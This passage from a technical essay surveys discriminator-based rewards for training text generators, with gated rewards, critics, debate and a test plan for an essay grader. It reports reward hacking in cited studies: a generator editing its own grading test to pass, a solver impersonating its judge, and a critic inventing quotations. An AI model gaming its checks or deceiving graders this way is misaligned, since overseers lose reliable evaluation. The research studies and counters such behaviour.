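A generator that matched the economists would sometimes write as well as the best of them, so someone could sample 16 essays and keep the best one. But the discriminator couldn't identify the best essay, because it would score all 16 at 0.5.

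To outperform the expert examples, a model needs information that they don't contain. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a learner that outperformed its demonstrations with an added reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. According to the paper, this worked partly because seeking novelty happened to suit the tasks. It would suit essays less well, because a reward for novelty could also reward fabrications, such as an invented survey.

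Readers don't always prefer the expert's work either. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers with graduate training in creative writing, and three AI models, to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The 28 expert readers strongly preferred the human excerpts to those from prompted models, while the 516 general readers preferred the AI excerpts for writing quality. An AI-text detector flagged 97 percent of these AI excerpts. A discriminator that separated the two sources this well would usually agree with the expert readers and disagree with the general ones. The general readers also barely agreed with one another, so their average preference is weak evidence about any particular pair.

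After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, the detector flagged only 3 percent of the AI excerpts, and expert readers preferred the AI excerpts for writing quality about 58 percent of the time. A discriminator trained to favour the human writers in this study would therefore have favoured the excerpts that expert readers liked less. But the models had learned from the acclaimed authors, while the human excerpts came from other writers imitating those authors. The experiment therefore doesn't show a model surpassing its own references, though it suggests that better references can help a model write better than a typical professional.

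### Style is easier to learn than correctness

A generator can also match the experts on qualities that are easy to see while staying far below them on the ones that matter most. The clearest evidence is a bug-fixing experiment by Damani and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on 22,000 faulty programs from programming competitions, each paired with a human's fix, and tested it on 500 others. They used unit tests to check whether each fix worked. They also counted the tokens each fix inserted or deleted, because human programmers usually change as little as possible.

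With the discriminator's score as the only reward, the generator learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its accuracy didn't improve. Fine-tuning had much the same result.

In principle, correctness was a strong clue to whether a human had written a fix. If all the human fixes worked and half of the generator's did, a discriminator that judged only whether a fix worked would score working fixes 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 and failing ones 0. Those scores would have been almost as useful as a verifier's. But the discriminator couldn't run the programs, and predicting what a program will do is much harder than noticing that someone has rewritten it.

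Bou and colleagues trained discriminators that learned to reward correct answers, but on tasks whose answers have little or no style. Bug fixes have some style and essays have a lot, so the bug-fixing result is the more relevant warning for essays.

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* includes a small demonstration of how much style a generator can pick up from training with a discriminator. The researchers trained a discriminator to tell the written reasoning of Google's Gemini from that of DeepSeek, then used it to train a generator that was never given Gemini's reasoning. Human experts could tell the generator's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3 percent of the time before this training and 55.9 percent afterwards, which is close to chance. The paper reports no gain in accuracy from this demonstration.

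### Multiplying the score by a check

Damani and colleagues' main method is a *gated reward*, which multiplies the discriminator's score by the result of a correctness check:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, 0 if it fails) × D

A failing fix gets zero reward, however human it looks. The generator's average reward is its pass rate multiplied by the average discriminator score, D, of its passing fixes, so the reward rises if the generator fixes more bugs or makes its passing fixes look more human.

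This reward raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent and kept the edits close in size to human ones. With 500 test programs, the standard error is about 2 points, so chance can't explain the gain. A generator trained on the unit tests alone reached similar accuracy but often rewrote the whole program despite instructions not to.

In one published example, a program uses the wrong symbol for powers and stores the output of a sorting command that returns nothing. The fine-tuned generator corrected only the first bug. The generator trained on unit tests replaced the program with a new one that was also wrong. The generator with the gated reward corrected both bugs and left most of the program unchanged.

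Every answer that passes the check scores higher than every answer that fails, so the grading can reward a model for being correct more often than the experts. It still can't reward a model for having better style than theirs. For example, some programs are so badly designed that a complete rewrite is the best fix, but if human programmers rarely do this, a working rewrite will score lower than a working patch.

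In the story experiment, the check was whether the LLM judge preferred the generated story to the human one. The final evaluation used a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, with different instructions. In that evaluation, the gated reward raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent. The discriminator alone raised it only slightly, and fine-tuning lowered it, partly because the fine-tuned generator's stories became repetitive.

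The generator trained only on the first judge's verdicts won slightly more often than the one trained with the gated reward, but its stories were less varied. GPT-5.5 classified 200 stories from each generator by 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. More than half of the stories from the judge-only generator had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of human stories. About 30 percent were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other generators. The gated-reward generator's stories had a mix of features closer to that of human stories.

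The judge and the discriminator limited each other's faults here. An ominous tone may help a story win, but once it becomes more common in generated stories than in human ones, it also lowers D. The same combination could work for essays, with a judge comparing each generated essay to an economist's. But an LLM judge is a much weaker check than unit tests, and even the improved stories lost 78 percent of their comparisons.

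### When the check can be cheated

Damani and colleagues also tested the gated reward with a check that was easy to cheat. In Countdown-Code, a version of the Countdown puzzle, the generator returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. The generator is told to leave the test unchanged, but the reward depends on whether the solution passes the returned version of the test, so the generator can earn full reward by editing the test to accept anything. The researchers measured true accuracy with the original test.

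The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter generator on demonstrations from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, then trained it further with different rewards. When the reward came only from the returned test, the generator cheated in more than 96 percent of its answers with each of the three KL penalties they tried. With the gated reward, it cheated in about 1 percent, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent, close to that of a generator trained on the original test.

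This result is better than the theory predicts, because 10 percent of the demonstrations also cheated. Suppose the discriminator's score depends only on whether an answer cheats, and 1 percent of the generator's passing answers do. The ideal score is then 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) = 0.91 for cheating and 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99) = 0.48 for honest work. Because cheating scores higher, it should have become more common again, until it was at least as common as in the demonstrations.

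The most likely explanation is that the discriminator was still training on old drafts. The run lasted just over 100 steps, so stored drafts from the early surge of cheating would have kept the score for cheating low. In a longer run, the generator might have learned to cheat about as often as o4-mini did. Economists' bad habits might likewise be slow to appear in a generator's essays, so a short trial could miss them.

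Multiplying the two scores worked much better than adding them. The example below shows why, using illustrative values of D for a discriminator that has learned to recognise cheating.

| Answer | Check | D | Check × D | Check + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Edited test | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

The sum and the product of the rewards both rank the honest, correct answer first. But early in training, the generator solves only 20 percent of the problems honestly. With the sum, an honest attempt scores 0.2 × 1.50 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.70 on average, while cheating scores 1.02 every time. Honest attempts score higher on average only once the generator can solve over 52 percent of the problems, and a generator that has switched to cheating gets little practice at solving them. With the product, an honest attempt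 scores 0.10 on average and cheating scores 0.02, so honesty has the higher average from the start.

In the bug-fixing experiment, the choice of formula made little difference. The generator had no easy way to cheat the unit tests, and smaller edits raised D under either formula.

Even when the check is reliable, multiplying it by D means that a correct but highly unusual answer earns almost nothing. A trainer could soften this by multiplying the check by (0.5 + 0.5 × D) instead, so that every passing answer earns at least 0.5. In the Countdown-Code example, however, cheating would then earn 0.51, while an early honest attempt would earn only 0.15 on average. This change is therefore safe only if the check is hard to cheat.

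A check can also fail by covering too little. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the verifier checked only the last pair, so it gave the same reward to correct answers and to answers copied from a misleading hint. For the transport essay, a check that every cited paper exists would pass an essay whose citations are real but don't support its claims. The discriminator would have to catch such an essay by itself.

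### Showing the discriminator weak human work

A discriminator that sees only expert and generated work doesn't have to learn how good human work differs from bad. To try to correct this in video generation, Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, trained a grader on good real videos, generated videos, and real videos that people had labelled as low quality, for example because nothing in them moved. They argue that without the low-quality real videos, a grader learns only "realness" and can succeed by detecting flaws that no viewer would notice.

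If s is the grader's score for a video, the loss is

log(1 + exp(s(generated) − s(good))) + ½ × log(1 + exp(s(weak) − s(good)))

The first term is the usual pairwise loss, which falls as the good video scores further above the generated one. The second term applies the same loss to the good and weak videos, with half the weight. Even if generated videos become indistinguishable from good real ones, the second term still trains the grader to score good videos above weak ones.

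The effect on essays follows from the density ratio. In this loss, generated examples make up two thirds of the negatives and weak human ones the other third, so the ideal score is

log[good(y) / (⅔ × generator(y) + ⅓ × weak(y))] + c

Suppose the generator already matches the good economists, and weaker writers produce careful, mixed and fabricated essays with probabilities 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50.

| Essay | Good economists and generator | Weak writers | Score without weak essays | Score with weak essays |
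|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Fabricated | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.39 |

Without the weak essays, the discriminator provides no further training signal. The weak essays show that fabrication is a fault and not just something experts occasionally do. With them, the discriminator still scores careful essays higher, and the generator can learn to write better essays than the good economists. If the discriminator stays ideal, training settles when the generator writes careful essays 87 percent of the time, mixed ones 13 percent and fabricated ones never.

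Su and colleagues never remove the weak-video term while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how much it contributes. Their full method raised a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator's total score on a standard benchmark from 83.96 to 84.92. It also avoided a collapse seen in other runs, where the generator ended up making videos in which almost nothing moved. Those runs differed only in how the generator used the grader's scores, so the weak examples weren't enough to keep training stable. The full method stops rewarding a generated video once it scores as high as the matching real one, which helped with stability but also brings back a ceiling on the reward.

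For the transport essays, the weak examples could be rejected journal submissions or student essays with low marks. Both would give the discriminator new shortcuts. For instance, students use simpler vocabulary than economists, so it might learn to penalize plain writing. The economists' own early drafts would be safer, because each draft has the same author, topic and position as the finished essay, and the remaining differences are mostly improvements. Someone would still have to confirm that the later version is better, so the method would lose some of the advantage of not relying on human judgements of quality.

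### Critics that look for specific errors

Some graders check a text for particular faults instead of judging whether an expert wrote it. An essay can then be better than any expert's without losing reward, but it is hard to know whether the faults these graders find are real.

*RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to name one thing in each text that is probably wrong, and an outside *validator* checks it. If the validator confirms the error, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. An ideal critic always finds an error if there is one, so against it the generator earns a reward only for a text with no errors. The validator has to check only the claims the critic names.

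The main experiment in *RLAC* trained 8-billion-parameter models to write eight-sentence biographies, and the validator compared each suspicious claim with Wikipedia. The share of correct claims rose from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7 percent and used more than five times as many checks. The validator also measured the final result, so errors it missed in training would also be missing from the score.

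Two further tests on a 4-billion-parameter model showed that the method depends on the validator's verdicts and on training the critic alongside the generator. When the researchers replaced the verdicts with random ones, the share of correct claims fell to 60.7 percent, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9 percent. When they froze the critic, the share rose to 82.5 percent, slightly higher than with a co-trained critic, but mainly because the generator wrote less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 with the co-trained critic. An essay generator could similarly replace figures with vague statements that nobody can check.

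*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* scores reasoning slice by slice to find faults in logic rather than in facts. The generator's reward is the share of slices judged sound, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. Adding the two rewards is less risky here than in Countdown-Code because the generator can't edit the stored answer. The discriminator earns rewards for telling reference slices from generated ones and for slice verdicts that agree with whether the final answer was correct.

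On a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter generator solved 56.3 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning and 61.3 percent with this method. Training the discriminator only to identify the source gave 60.2 percent, and training it only to agree with the answers gave 59.4 percent. The differences are small, but they suggest that resemblance to good reasoning and evidence of correctness both helped. A transport essay has no final answer, so economists could instead label a sample of passages as sound or unsound, much as the researchers used o4-mini's labels to prepare their discriminator.

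In debate training, the critic argues to a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. The judge, a weaker, frozen model, read the solution and the criticism, then decided whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. In a shorter account with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the critic can be one-sided because only the first solution matters after training.

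Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge, and later in training almost all of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Debate prevented this and raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent when a verifier supplied the reward. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining, which would help anyone who has no answer key for choosing when to stop training.

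The critic also produced deceptive arguments. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. It then relied partly on bold type and trivial objections to the wording of a problem, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. A word limit also makes subtle errors harder to explain, and showing why an argument about transport fails may take more than 150 words.

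Brown-Cohen and Kenton see debate as a way to train on tasks such as writing and open-ended research, but the experiments cover only mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to separate sound from persuasive reasoning when there is no objective answer. For example, on whether transport should be free, the critic could always argue forcefully for the opposite position, and the judge might treat a reasonable disagreement as an error.

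Each kind of critic suits different faults in an essay:

| Method | Essay faults it could catch | Outside check it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAC* | An invented survey or a wrong passenger figure | A search tool or dataset that can confirm each suspected error |
| *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* | A conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence in the same passage | Passages that economists have labelled as sound or unsound |
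| Debate | A missing counterargument, or two claims on different pages that conflict | A judge that can tell a serious objection from a forceful one |

Any of these could also serve as the check in a gated reward, where the discriminator's score counts only for essays that pass. Economists would have to decide which errors are serious enough to fail an essay. Suppose an essay makes 40 checkable claims and each has a 98 percent chance of being correct. Only 45 percent of such essays would contain no errors. Under *RLAC*'s rule with a perfect critic, the rest would receive no reward, whether the error was a misspelled street name or a false claim about car traffic.

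## Using and testing a discriminator as a grader

When a discriminator is used only to pick the best of several drafts or to compare two language models, no generator learns to exploit the discriminator's mistakes. This removes the strongest pressure towards gaming the score, but the score still has to reflect quality.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

Cai and colleagues used a knockout tournament to choose among drafts. The trained generator writes up to 16 drafts, and the discriminator compares them two at a time, so 16 drafts take 15 matches. The discriminator gives four verdicts per match. The draft listed first advances if it wins at least three, and otherwise the draft listed second advances.

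| Task | Generator's parameters | One draft | After the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, puzzles solved | 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 75.0% |
| DeepMath, problems solved | 1.5 billion | 41.6% | 53.6% |
| DeepMath, problems solved | 7 billion | 57.8% | 68.4% |
| Poetry, wins against the published poem | 1.5 billion | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the published poem | 3 billion | 17.2% | 21.9% |
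| Poetry, wins against the published poem | 7 billion | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The tournament helped most on Countdown, where answers are easiest to check. The 7-billion-parameter generator's accuracy on DeepMath rose each time the number of drafts doubled, to 61.2 percent with two, 63.4 percent with four and 65.3 percent with eight. On poetry, all the changes in win rate could be due to chance.

The discriminator was trained to tell expert answers from generated ones, but in a tournament it compares two generated answers. This training still helps on maths, because recognising an expert's answer mostly means recognising a correct one. Two generated poems, however, may share whatever distinguishes them from published poems, which leaves the discriminator little basis for choosing between them. If it calls such a pair a tie, the poem listed second advances, and the tournament winner is chosen at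 random. Wiliński and colleagues also got only a modest gain when they picked the best of 16 similar drafts.

A knockout is also sensitive to noise. Suppose one of 16 essays is clearly the best and each verdict favours it with probability 0.8. With one verdict per match, the best essay wins all four rounds with probability 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. With four independent verdicts per match and the rule above, that rises to about 64 percent. Extra verdicts don't help if the errors repeat, for instance because the discriminator overrates a rival's impressive citations every time.

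Comparing every draft with every other avoids eliminating a good draft after one bad comparison, but 16 drafts then need 120 comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise and tests it on computer tasks. The method arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a judge's preference for one position cancels out on average. The method then compares the leaders with all the other candidates and with each other. With 16 drafts and three leaders, this takes 58 comparisons, of which 16 are in the ring, 39 are between leaders and the rest, and 3 are among the leaders.

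Their judge was a prompted Gemini model. They raised its accuracy on pairs from 73.1 to 77.5 percent by averaging 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of taking one coarse verdict. A discriminator with a scalar head already gives finely graded scores, and it needs to read each of the 16 essays only once.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, had earlier used a discriminator built from demonstrations to select drafts. The demonstrations were GPT-4's answers to two sets of chat prompts, one testing helpfulness and the other harmlessness. Sun and van der Schaar argue that a discriminator trained to separate GPT-4's answers from a small model's would learn to recognize GPT-4's choice of verbs and formats. They therefore fine-tuned the small model on GPT-4's answers, then trained the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers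 from the original model's. This discriminator chose better drafts than two others that used GPT-4's answers directly as the positive examples.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the selected drafts beat the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers in 67.7 percent of comparisons on harmlessness and 93.2 percent on helpfulness. Compared with drafts selected by a reward model trained on preference data, they did better on harmlessness (42.2 percent wins, 22.7 percent losses) but worse on helpfulness (31.8 percent wins, 38.3 percent losses). GPT-4 was both the expert and the judge, so some of the wins may reflect a bias toward its own style.

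For the transport essays, this method would favour whatever changed when the generator was fine-tuned on the economists' work, which is useful only if the change was an improvement. In the story experiment by Damani and colleagues, fine-tuning made stories repetitive and lowered their win rate, and a grader built this way might have learned to score the repetitive ones higher.

### Comparing two models

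Researchers used classifiers to measure text quality well before the recent work on essays and reasoning. Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, trained a classifier to tell human email replies from those of Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggests answers. It was right 62.5 percent of the time, but it relied too heavily on length, favouring long replies even when they were incoherent. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that a system that fooled the classifier would also get better ratings from people. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, kept their evaluating classifier separate from the discriminator that trained their generator. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), Bruni and Fernandez tested the approach on 900 dialogue passages that people had also rated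 as real or generated. A classifier two-sample test, the statistical version of the idea, trains a classifier on part of two samples and checks whether its accuracy on the rest is higher than guessing would explain. HUSE (2019) classifies texts by a human judgement and a model's probability, and covers both quality and variety. MAUVE (2021) groups texts by their numerical representations and compares how often each source falls into each group, without training a discriminator.

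Kannan and Vinyals suggested that each research group could provide its own discriminator, so that people could test a new system against several. A single discriminator isn't enough, because it has learned the faults of one model. Suppose model A, like the original generator in the three-essay example, writes careful, mixed and fabricated essays with probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. Model B's probabilities are 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, and the experts' are still 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The table gives each model's average score from an ideal pairwise discriminator, with the constant c set to zero.

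| Generated essays in the discriminator's training | Model A's average score | Model B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's only | −0.96 | 0.00 |
| Model B's only | −0.08 | −0.57 |
| Equal numbers from both | −0.82 | −0.39 |

Each model loses under the discriminator trained against it. Model A's discriminator mainly penalizes fabricated evidence and model B's penalizes weak arguments, so the winner depends on which discriminator is used. Training one discriminator on negatives from both models removes this disadvantage, because it learns both models' faults and scores both by the same standard. Here it ranks model B higher. Averaging the scores in the first two rows gives the same order, which supports Kannan and Vinyals's suggestion.

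Both models should write essays of the same length on the same prompts and contribute equally to the pool. A third model might have a fault that the first two lack, such as copying whole arguments from a working paper. Whoever runs the comparison then has to add the third model's essays, retrain the discriminator and regrade everything.

Training a separate discriminator for each model and comparing their accuracies wouldn't distinguish the models in this example. The best possible accuracy on single essays is 75 percent for both, because accuracy measures how far a model's mix of essays is from the experts'. Too many weak arguments and too much fabricated evidence count the same, though most readers would judge them differently.

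### How well other graders agree with experts

A discriminator is worth building only if it grades better or more cheaply than the alternatives. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared language models with expert graders on 235 persuasive essays by school pupils, which experts had marked from 1 to 6. It scored the models by their average distance from the experts' mark, rescaled so that different scales could be compared.

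With one rubric in one prompt, GPT-4o had an error of 0.119, or about 0.6 of a mark if the rescaling divides by the range of marks. GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.134. Three administrative assistants, who graded 47 essays each, had an error of 0.159. Prometheus 2, an open model fine-tuned to grade text, had an error of 0.286, which the researchers attribute mainly to its older and weaker base model. More elaborate methods increased GPT-4o's error, to 0.155 when it graded essays on a list of weighted criteria and to 0.333 with an automatically optimised prompt.

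These errors don't show how often a grader would rank two essays correctly. If the experts' marks followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one mark, giving every essay the average mark would produce an error of about 0.16, no worse than the assistants'. Pupils' essays also probably vary more in quality than 16 drafts by one generator, which makes them easier to rank.

Two studies directly measured graders' choices between stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders could pick the preferred story out of four on 1,133 prompts. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs that professional screenwriters labelled.

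| Study | Random guessing | Best prompted model | Best specially trained grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, one story from four | 25% | 66.3% (GPT-4o) | 75.0% |
| Li and colleagues, one story from two | 50% | 62.0% (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 68.3% |

Picking the best of four is harder than picking the better of two. Under the Bradley–Terry model with three equally weak rivals, 75 percent accuracy on sets of four corresponds to about 90 percent on pairs, so the graders in *StoryAlign* did far better than those in the screenwriter study. One likely reason is that language models produced most of the *StoryAlign* rankings before people verified them, so the labels may partly reflect preferences the graders share. The prompted models in both studies are also old, and current ones may agree with experts more often.

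The best grader in the screenwriter study wrote out an analysis before choosing. A grader of the same size that output only a number agreed with the screenwriters 54.1 percent of the time, which could be due to chance with only 500 pairs. Written reasoning also had an advantage on DeepMath, but the screenwriter task is much closer to grading essays.

*StoryAlign* reports preliminary experiments in which graders trained on human stories paired with machine-written ones converged quickly but performed poorly. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between the two sources, so they made harder pairs. For about 10,000 of these, two language models continued the same story, but only one could see the human author's continuation, and the grader learned to prefer that model's version. Both versions had a machine's style, so they differed mainly in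 what that model had learned from the human continuation.

### A test plan for an essay grader

Some of the studies above have run parts of the plan proposed here, but none has run all of it on essays. Suppose someone has 2,000 essays by economists on many prompts, and a generator has written an essay to pair with each one. The plan tests whether a discriminator trained on most of these pairs can grade new essays.

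No prompt or author should appear in both the training set and the test set. Otherwise the discriminator could do well by memorizing one economist's fondness for semicolons, or the position the expert essays took on a prompt. This split can waste many essays. If authors and prompts are mixed at random, reserving 20 percent of the essays for testing requires setting aside about 45 percent of the authors and 45 percent of the prompts. That leaves 400 test essays and about 610 training essays. The other 990 are unusable because they combine a training author with a test prompt or the reverse. Giving each group of authors its own group of prompts from the start avoids this loss and leaves 1,600 for training.

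The two essays in each pair should have similar lengths, say within 10 percent of each other. A simple classifier given only word counts and formatting can test how well the pairs are matched. If its accuracy on the test pairs is 58 percent, a discriminator with 60 percent accuracy may have learned little beyond length and formatting.

With 400 test pairs, an accuracy of 60 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of

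1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.048

or about 5 points either way. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If they come from only 40 prompts, with ten pairs each, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the margin grows to 6.6 points. Many prompts with a few essays each are therefore better than a few prompts with many essays.

An accuracy of 60 percent wouldn't show whether the discriminator was responding to the arguments, so the plan needs four more checks.

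### Planting errors in good essays

One way to test the discriminator is to make two edited copies of each of 200 expert essays from the test set. One copy contains a planted flaw. For example, the original might report that most new bus passengers used to walk and conclude that car traffic barely changed, while the flawed copy keeps the evidence but concludes that car traffic collapsed. The other copy has a harmless edit of the same size in the same place. Without this second copy for comparison, a lower score for the flawed copy might only mean that editing had disturbed the economist's style.

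If the discriminator can't detect the flaw, the flawed copy will still score lower in about half the pairs. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only if the flawed copy scores lower in at least 115 of the 200 pairs. The results should be separated by type of flaw, such as a wrong sum, a false passenger figure, an invented survey or a conclusion that doesn't follow. A discriminator that catches bad inferences but misses invented surveys could still grade essays whose citations someone has already checked.

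Even an ideal discriminator ignores mistakes that economists and the generator make equally often, so a missed flaw doesn't always mean that the discriminator is too weak to detect it. Adding the flawed copies to the negatives might help. Xia and colleagues did something similar for stories, training on about 30,000 pairs of human stories and rewrites by a language model. The rewrites were tightly constrained, for instance changing only the ending so that the plot stopped making sense. If the essay discriminator also trains on planted flaws, a different editor should write the test flaws, because the discriminator could otherwise learn to recognise the editing.

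### Putting weak arguments in expert style

This check reverses the previous one. Economists choose 200 generated essays with weak arguments, and an editor rewrites each in the style of a journal article without changing its claims, evidence or reasoning. A second version of each essay keeps the original style but repairs the argument. An economist then confirms that only the style changed in the first version and only the argument changed in the second.

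The useful result is how the two gains compare. Suppose the new style raises the average score by 1.5 and the better argument raises it by 0.3. A generator trained on these scores would gain five times as much from imitating the style as from repairing the argument, and would probably learn the style first. If the better argument instead raises the score more, the discriminator is at least responding to something a reader would value. Some gain from style is reasonable, because clearer prose makes an argument easier to follow.

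A person should do the editing, or the same language model should produce both versions. If a model rewrites only the style, patterns in its writing may lower the score and hide the discriminator's preference for expert style.

### Blind grades from economists

The discriminator ranks generated essays, so the economists should compare pairs of generated essays without seeing its scores. At half an hour per essay, 200 pairs take each economist 200 hours. Two economists should read every pair, because a grader's agreement with one expert means little unless we know how often experts agree with each other. Experts often disagreed in the EuroExec study of business questions.

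Suppose the two economists prefer the same essay in 70 percent of pairs. If each pair has a better essay and each economist independently identifies it with probability q, then

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.70

which gives q = 0.82. Even a perfect grader would then agree with either economist on only 82 percent of pairs. A discriminator that agreed with each of them on 68 percent, the figure for the best story grader in the screenwriter study, would be almost as good a guide to one economist's choice as the other economist is. With 200 pairs, that figure has a margin of about 6.5 points.

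If the discriminator agrees with the economists on only 52 percent of pairs, it isn't useful for choosing drafts, even if it accurately distinguishes expert essays from generated ones. A language model prompted with a simple rubric should grade the same pairs. If that model agrees with the economists as often as the discriminator does, there is little reason to collect 2,000 expert essays.

The economists should also read a smaller set of pairs, each with one expert essay and one generated essay, and say which is better without being told the sources. Where they prefer the generated essay but the discriminator scores the expert's higher, the discriminator is rewarding a resemblance to the expert essays that readers don't want. If this happens often, the solution is to use better expert essays as references.

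### Grading again with a second discriminator

The last check needs a discriminator that has played no part in producing the essays. The simplest way to get one is to split the 1,600 training pairs in half, again by author and prompt, and train a discriminator on each half. The two discriminators should start from different language models but learn from the same generator's essays, so that their scores mean the same thing.

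When one discriminator picks the best of 16 drafts, only a second discriminator's score should count as a measure of how much the selection helped. If all 16 drafts are equally good and the first discriminator's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score will be about 1.8 points too high on average, because the most overrated draft wins. If the second discriminator's errors are independent of the first's, it will on average score the winner no higher than the other 15.

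The same comparison works for a trained generator. If training raises its essays' scores by 2.0 points on the first discriminator and 1.8 on the second, most of the gain doesn't depend on the first one's particular errors. If the gain on the second is only 0.2, the generator has mostly learned to exploit those errors. Gul and colleagues ran a strict version of this test on their simulated users.

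A large gain on both discriminators is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share blind spots, as the judges in the study by Liu and colleagues did. Even if the second discriminator confirms a gain, the economists should compare essays from before and after training. If they see no improvement, the best place to look for a shared blind spot is in the essays that both discriminators scored highly.
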